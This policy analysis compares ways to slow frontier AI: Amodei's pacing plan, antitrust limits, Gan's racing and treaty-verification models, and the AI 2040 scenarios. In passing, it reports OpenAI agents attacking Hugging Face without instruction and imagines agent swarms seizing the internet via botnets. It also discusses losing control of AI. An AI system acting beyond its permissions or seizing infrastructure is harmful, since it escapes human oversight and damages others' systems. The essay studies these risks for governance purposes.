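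In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice and stop if he were wrong. The promise has no condition about rivals, so as written it is stronger than the one in the scaling policy. But it applies only if Anthropic's leaders give up a belief on which they founded the company. It is more likely that they will think a particular model is probably safe and some of their staff will disagree, as at OpenBrain.

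### Amodei's three steps

The main proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) would remove much of the need for a company to slow down alone. Amodei argues for acting now because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He worries that in 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

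He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
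3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that with current models, "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

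Amodei hopes for more time than a halt would give. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he sees the lead over China as a limit on how much democracies can slow down. With a seven-month lead and China's speed unchanged, American companies would have to continue at about 40 percent of China's speed to stay ahead for a year, and at about 70 percent to stay ahead for two. His hope is therefore consistent with the moderate slowdown he proposes.

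The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises him for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if chip controls and measures against distillation slowed China down by more. The newspaper's point about verification is harder to answer. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training a more capable successor looks exactly like one where it is answering users' questions, so nobody can monitor self-improvement the way they count missiles by satellite.

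Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, so the second step means little unless the first one works. According to Zvi, by December companies had let evaluators in but hadn't given them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and would pace frontier development as a whole. As Zvi quotes him, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

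### The other companies reply

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

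Neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman's only firm promise was to let in evaluators, who can monitor AI development without slowing it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Delaying releases wouldn't slow development inside the companies.

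The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposal is self-interested, because heavy regulation would stifle new companies while established ones could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, and says Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

The objection is strong against rules that apply to every developer, but weaker against limits on frontier companies alone, which would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while newcomers caught up. It also gives the public a good reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, since companies that set their own limits could use them to protect their profits.

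### What the White House has done

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and, according to The New Indian Express, called fear of AI a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". For anyone who believes this, even a high risk of an accident may not justify giving up months of lead.

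On 29 September, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. An auditor could find that a company had followed all its procedures while developing AI as fast as it could.

The government has also begun to study the question. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises a law that sets up a committee under the Secretary of Defense to assess where AI is heading, its risks and what adversaries are doing. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. According to Amodei, the White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. None of these measures forces any company to slow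 down, and in November Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain.

This could change quickly after a serious accident. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than a lack of technology. The paper is about a deal with China, but a domestic slowdown needs even less technology, because the government can send auditors into American companies without another country's permission.

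### What companies may agree on

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts treat some kinds as illegal per se, whatever their benefits, including agreements among competitors whose sole purpose is to restrict output.

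A pact between companies to slow AI development might count as a per se antitrust violation. If it did, Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. A court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers some joint research but gives only partial protection.

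The agreement most likely to survive an antitrust challenge does the least to slow the race. Companies could agree on checkpoints. For example, they could require a model that can exploit software flaws by itself to pass certain alignment tests before they develop it further. But a checkpoint that delayed every company would also restrict their output. In a footnote, Amodei asks for government mediation or antitrust waivers. A company can also slow down on its own or because a law requires it, without any agreement with competitors.

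*America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might be enough to slow the frontier while preserving the national lead, though it calls this speculation. If so, an antitrust waiver could do much to slow development without Congress having to limit the pace, but this would still depend on every major company choosing to sign an agreement.

### What a government could order

In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the president uses the Defense Production Act. The act lets a president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It can also protect some government-sponsored voluntary agreements from antitrust claims, which might help companies that want to coordinate their pace of development.

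The act's main purpose is to get things made, so it is much less clear whether it would support an order to slow a whole industry down. The scenarios don't test this. They use the act to move compute into one company, which stops its rivals but lets that company go faster.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing now with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Auditors with extensive access to each company could check how it used its compute, and whistleblowers could report cheating. Alternatively, the government could let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get each model before it could help build the next one.

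The group prefers a legal limit on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a threshold, such as 1 percent a month. Each company could choose how to comply, perhaps by using a safer but less efficient design. OpenBrain's committee could have used this kind of standard of proof.

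But the risk estimates would be subjective, and the group warns that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on research compute treats all frontier companies alike. A country could reasonably prefer the risk limit if it trusted its regulators, and might otherwise accept the cruder compute limit.

### Private gains and shared risks

Companies have strong reasons not to slow down even when they believe the danger is real. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies choose how much compute to put into making AI more capable. Whoever gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all three. In his main example, racing companies go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. If a rule designed for their joint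 interest set the same share of compute for this research at all three, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

To see why the companies race, Gan asks how much danger an extra month would have to remove before they accepted the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up:

- Companies acting together care about speed only because they prefer profits sooner. They accept a month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 points, where a total of 100 points means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.
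- A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the delay has to remove three times as much, or 0.75 points.
- At racing speed, a month's delay would remove 8.3 points. Companies that refuse even this must expect to lose a great deal by falling behind, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 points or so to the contest for the prize.

If the risk starts at 75 percent, removing 8.3 points would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. In the model, a company turns down this reduction because it could lose the market with a one-month delay.

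Gan's result depends on the assumption that companies put half their compute into research. He chose the strength of competition to produce that split, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition is the main cause. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces that split. The 69-month figure also depends on everyone following the rule, and China wouldn't have to follow an American one.

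Gan finds that when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk to about 54 percent, still far above the risk under a common speed limit. Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published their research immediately, because no one could get ahead. But publishing would put a national lead at risk, since Chinese companies would read the research too.

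AI companies have a lot of money at stake. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts commercial rivals with the scientists who agreed on limits for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975. It compares the AI companies to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

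A president has more reason than a company to consider the whole risk, because he is responsible for the public and can slow all American companies at once. But he also has a rival in China, and if he sees a Chinese victory as the worst possible outcome, he has the same incentive to race as a company does.

### Why next month always looks better

Decision-makers can nearly always find a reason to put off slowing down. Slowing down shortens the lead immediately, and the loss is easy to state in months, while the warning signs are open to dispute. For example, IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its Mythos models put AI on a faster trend, but Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a sign of what a stronger swarm could do, but admits it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

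Waiting to spend the lead can also be right for a while, because the evidence and the AI assistants will improve. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in an intelligence explosion.

But the late period may be very short. In Gan's example, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automated engineering to surpassing human scientists, and about three months to go the rest of the way. He assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in those last three months, which makes them, on average, 15 times as dangerous per month as the earlier ones. Officials who waited would seem to have been right for more than a year. If they then needed three months to pass a law, it would take effect when the dangerous period was over.

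IFP proposes an "if-then" version of pacing, in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety work. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could make compromise easier, since people who doubt that AI research will speed up much can agree to a rule they don't expect to take effect.

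IFP wants the government to start with measures that would be worth having even if the danger proved small. Its 23 recommendations include:

- giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly
- deciding which agency is responsible for what
- requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and protecting whistleblowers
- improving intelligence on foreign AI projects
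- developing ways to verify how data centres use their chips.

Seven more recommendations are meant to extend the American lead, through measures such as stricter chip controls and better protection for model weights. A longer lead would give a future president more months to spend on safety. But trying to extend it could also become another reason to delay slowing down, as it was for the officials who told Qian that the United States needed a larger lead but couldn't say how large.

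IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis, so officials would still have to choose them. But they could do so before any particular model was at stake, and without a leaked memo forcing them to decide within days.

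## How spending the lead compares with the alternatives

A US government that wanted more time for safety could spend its current lead, but it could also try to enlarge the lead first, sabotage Chinese AI or negotiate with China. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, explores most of these choices from the same starting point. AI dominates the scenario's 2028 presidential election, and the new administration chooses a plan in 2029. If nobody in the scenario slows down, superintelligence arrives in about 2030.

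### Why AI 2040 ranks burning the lead so low

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which the AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". Eli Lifland, a co-author, ranks Plan S, an indefinite halt, second. He considers it much better than fighting China (Plan B), spending the lead (Plan C) or racing (Plan D).

Plan C takes place in 2030, when officials can see that AI is about to automate AI research completely. The US government presses the leading company to pause for a few months during the intelligence explosion, so that researchers can work on aligning and controlling its AI. The United States neither sabotages China nor makes a deal with it. *AI 2040* considers this better than racing but still a bad plan, for three reasons:

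1. A few months are probably too little time.
2. Even if the resulting superintelligence is reliably obedient, the question of whom it obeys is alarming.
3. The risk of a third world war is too high.

The first objection is weaker if the leader slows down instead of stopping. In the model Gan uses in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader at full speed puts half its compute into making AI more capable. If it cut that share to 0.85 percent, getting from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists would take about 47 months instead of 18. A follower that started six months behind would catch up just as the leader finished. The six-month lead would therefore have given the leader about 29 extra months.

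Such a tiny share is enough because the model's compute doubles every six months and the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. But small errors matter a lot. At a share of 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months.

Gan also finds that some ways of slowing down can make the leader's AI safer but increase the risk to the world. Two examples are a monthly limit on risk and a delay before companies can use a new model for AI research. Both slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets a racing follower catch up and build dangerous AI of its own.

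More time does not answer the second objection. Successful alignment research makes an AI do what the people in charge of it want, so it gives those people more power. If one company or a small committee controls the AI during the pause, that company or committee will still control it afterwards. Plan A tries to avoid this by letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.

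### Enlarging the lead first

The simplest remedy for a short lead is to lengthen it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12–24 months by tightening export controls and disrupting distillation. It says Chinese labs have world-class talent but too few chips. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Since labs need computing power to discover better algorithms, Anthropic expects the American advantage in hardware to produce a lasting advantage in research.

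A 24-month lead would be far more useful than a seven-month one, but extending the lead that far would take 17 months even if Chinese progress stopped completely. If China continued at half the American speed, it would take 34 months, or from May 2026 until March 2029. A 12-month lead is much more realistic, since reaching it would take only ten months with China at half speed.

Anthropic also argues for a large lead on safety grounds. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. The paper adds that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing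 safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

These are good reasons to want a larger lead, but they don't show that anyone would spend it on safety. The paper's stated objective is to create and *maintain* a lead, and it calls a margin of 12–24 months "enormously advantageous". It also predicts that better AI will speed up work on chips, biotechnology and weapons. All of these are reasons to keep the lead once it exists.

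Four months after the paper appeared, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed both slowing down and staying ahead, so he evidently sees no contradiction between the two. A government that agreed with him could decide in advance how large a lead would trigger a slowdown. Without such a commitment, a government that set out to enlarge its lead first could easily end up just racing.

China would also react to the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has argued that trying to strangle China's AI progress might prompt it to seize Taiwan's chip factories, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Those factories make 44 percent of the chips used in American technology. The export controls of 2022–2026 did not lead to an invasion, but China then had less reason to think AI would decide the balance of power.

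### Sabotage, and who strikes first

In Plan B of *AI 2040*, the United States enlarges its lead by attacking Chinese data centres and chip factories, and the campaign escalates to physical strikes. Sabotage doesn't require China's consent and could provide more time than a company's own lead. Marsh preferred the 2025 version of Plan B to a slowdown led by companies, although that version involved racing China with the government's full support, which the same post calls "pretty terrible".

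The main problem with Plan B is how it ends. Marsh describes two ways the United States could end such a race. It could build a human-controlled AI powerful enough to dominate China and everyone else. Or it could hand control to superhuman AIs earlier, before anyone knows whether they are aligned, because that might make a decisive advantage much easier to achieve. Successful sabotage would thus give the United States more time, but also give China more reason to fear how the United States would use that time.

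The country that is behind can use sabotage as well. In 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten to disable any rival's project that seems close to giving that rival dominance. The threat could hold both countries back, but it could also start a war if one of them misjudged how close the other was to dominance.

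A government that fears permanent defeat might attack even if it expected the war to go badly. Suppose China sees a 60 percent chance of permanent defeat if it waits. An attack would cut this to 30 percent but carry a separate 20 percent chance of a war as disastrous as that defeat. The total chance of disaster would be 44 percent, so attacking would look better than waiting. If an American pause reduced the chance of defeat from waiting to 40 percent, China would do better to wait.

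A pause should make war less likely at first, because China gains ground every month without fighting. The danger could return near the end of the pause. If the United States kept several times as much compute as China and planned to speed up again, China's relative position would be strongest just before that happened, and it might never have a better moment to attack. American officials would be similarly tempted to sabotage China shortly before it caught up, since that would be their last chance to do so from a position of superiority.

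A pause also reassures China only if China can verify it, which it can't do from outside the data centres. The United States might stop for seven months while China prepared for the superintelligence it thought the Americans were building. The United States could let Chinese inspectors in to confirm the pause, but it would then have accepted one of the hardest parts of a treaty without getting anything in return.

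### What Plans A and S would do

Plan A focuses on chips because large numbers of them are hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials would use manufacturers' sales records to trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, then move them into jointly audited data centres. The monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop.

The two countries would then raise their shared limit on AI capability together. In 2035 they would pause at about the level of top human experts and use those AIs for alignment research, before moving on to superintelligence in 2040. Frontier data centres would publish their training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Keeping research secret would therefore matter much less.

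China could still hide 1.5 percent of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to become dangerous, and gives it less than a 10 percent chance of success. One reader of the group's blog replied that China might run such a project anyway, since signing the deal would slow the Americans whether or not the project worked. *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

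A more likely failure is that the deal falls apart. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that *AI 2040* gives the deal roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, and gives Plan A only a 3–15 percent chance of happening at all. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how both governments would see what every chip was doing, but not how they would decide what to allow.

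A breakdown could leave the world in more danger than before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal held software back. If the deal then collapsed, companies would have 10,000 times as much compute to start an intelligence explosion with. Plan A would make the new compute easy to destroy. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or would build its own new data centres in third countries, where its rival could destroy them without bloodshed. That might work, but governments would have to accept that their rival could switch off much of their economy.

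Plan S avoids some of this by halting capability research. In the version Lifland prefers, the halt would last at least three to five years, and progress afterward would be much slower than in Plan A. A halt is simpler to run because officials don't have to keep judging which new models are safe enough to train.

Lifland still prefers Plan A because he puts the chance of an international deal dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years at 35–40 percent. If either plan collapsed after three years, researchers would have had the same amount of time, but they would have had better AI assistants under Plan A because AIs would have kept improving. A secret project would also be more of a threat under Plan S, because the rest of the world would not be advancing its AI.

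Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, disagrees about the value of those assistants. He thinks humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers, according to a quote in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He sees Plan A mainly as a way to produce evidence that might persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. If he is right, spending the lead would be even worse than Plan A, because it depends on the same kind of assistants and gives people far less time to notice the wrong answers.

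### How a lead could support a treaty

Spending a lead and negotiating a treaty can work together, since a lead gives a country time to respond if its rival cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that time. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If China secretly resumes, the United States has until China reaches the frozen American level to find out and restart. Gan calls this the response window. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate of catch-up time, this window starts at 12 months.

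Even if nobody cheats at first, data centres keep growing during the pause, so a country that began cheating later would close the same gap in less time.

Gan then asks whether each government would rather comply. In the main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A cheat whose rival finds out in time ends up in the open race. If *p* is the chance of that happening, cheating is worth:

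*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32 percent, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But they need to work harder as the window shrinks, because they have less time to reach that 32 percent. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the costs Gan assumes, that pays for a detection rate of 0.056 a month.

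| Months into the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Affordable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can therefore last 18.9 months. Verified safety research in both countries would extend this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could never make the deal.

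Gan says that some of the payoffs are not based on evidence, so the dates are only illustrations. The direction of the result is more robust, because it depends only on compute growing and inspections being costly. That result is a problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Limiting the growth of compute would push the dates back, but Plan A lets compute grow, partly so that AI can do more useful work.

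The calculation also shows how weak this kind of deterrence is. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive to a government with exactly these payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy. However, successful cheating might not be worth much, because in Gan's model the United States still reaches the final milestone first after China overtakes it during a 36-month pause. Cheating therefore helps a country only if it can use a temporary lead before the final milestone is reached.

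The model implies a limit on how much of its lead a country should spend before it has a deal. If the United States halts alone, China catches up in 12 months, and each month of the halt shortens the response window by a month. After about five months, the window would be down to 6.9 months, the minimum for an agreement at Gan's costs. A government that spent seven months on safety before opening negotiations would be too late to reach one.

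A compute advantage also matters. If China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is below the minimum from the first day. Export controls could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce, though they may also make China less willing to negotiate one.

A treaty also needs to protect China from American cheating. Gan assumes that a secret American advance would take 12 months to become decisive. A larger American lead would probably shorten that time and give China less reason to sign. This fits Stafford and Trager's finding that the best gap for a bargain is neither too large nor too small. It is also a serious problem for Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. China might listen more carefully to a country two years ahead but would have less reason to trust its promise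 to stop.

In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause under a treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe to 27 percent, only two percentage points lower than if the leader paused alone. A treaty's advantage is that the pause can continue. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, provided that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists can also end the danger from the other country's AI.

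### The options side by side

The table compares the plans by how much time they might gain. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that time is an imperfect measure, because the risk depends more on how people use that time, particularly on how much safety work they can get from AI. The figures for enlarging the lead and for Plan B also assume that the US government eventually spends the time on safety.

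| Option | Time gained | Consent needed | Dependence on secrecy | Main way of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race (Plan D) | None | None | High | People lose control of AI |
| Burn the lead (Plan C) | A few months | Leading company | High | Time runs out before the safety work is done |
| Slow all US companies (C+) | About a year; longer if China depends heavily on US progress | US government | High | China steals the models or catches up sooner than expected |
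| Enlarge the lead first | 12–24 months | US government and chipmaking allies | High | Nobody spends the lead, or China reacts with force |
| Fight China (Plan B) | 1–3 years | US government | High, for models and for sabotage plans | War |
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | About 10 years | United States and China | Low for research, high for model weights | The deal collapses after compute has grown enormously |
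| Indefinite halt (Plan S) | At least 3–5 years | United States, China and eventually other countries | Low | The deal collapses with little safety progress, or a secret project gets ahead |
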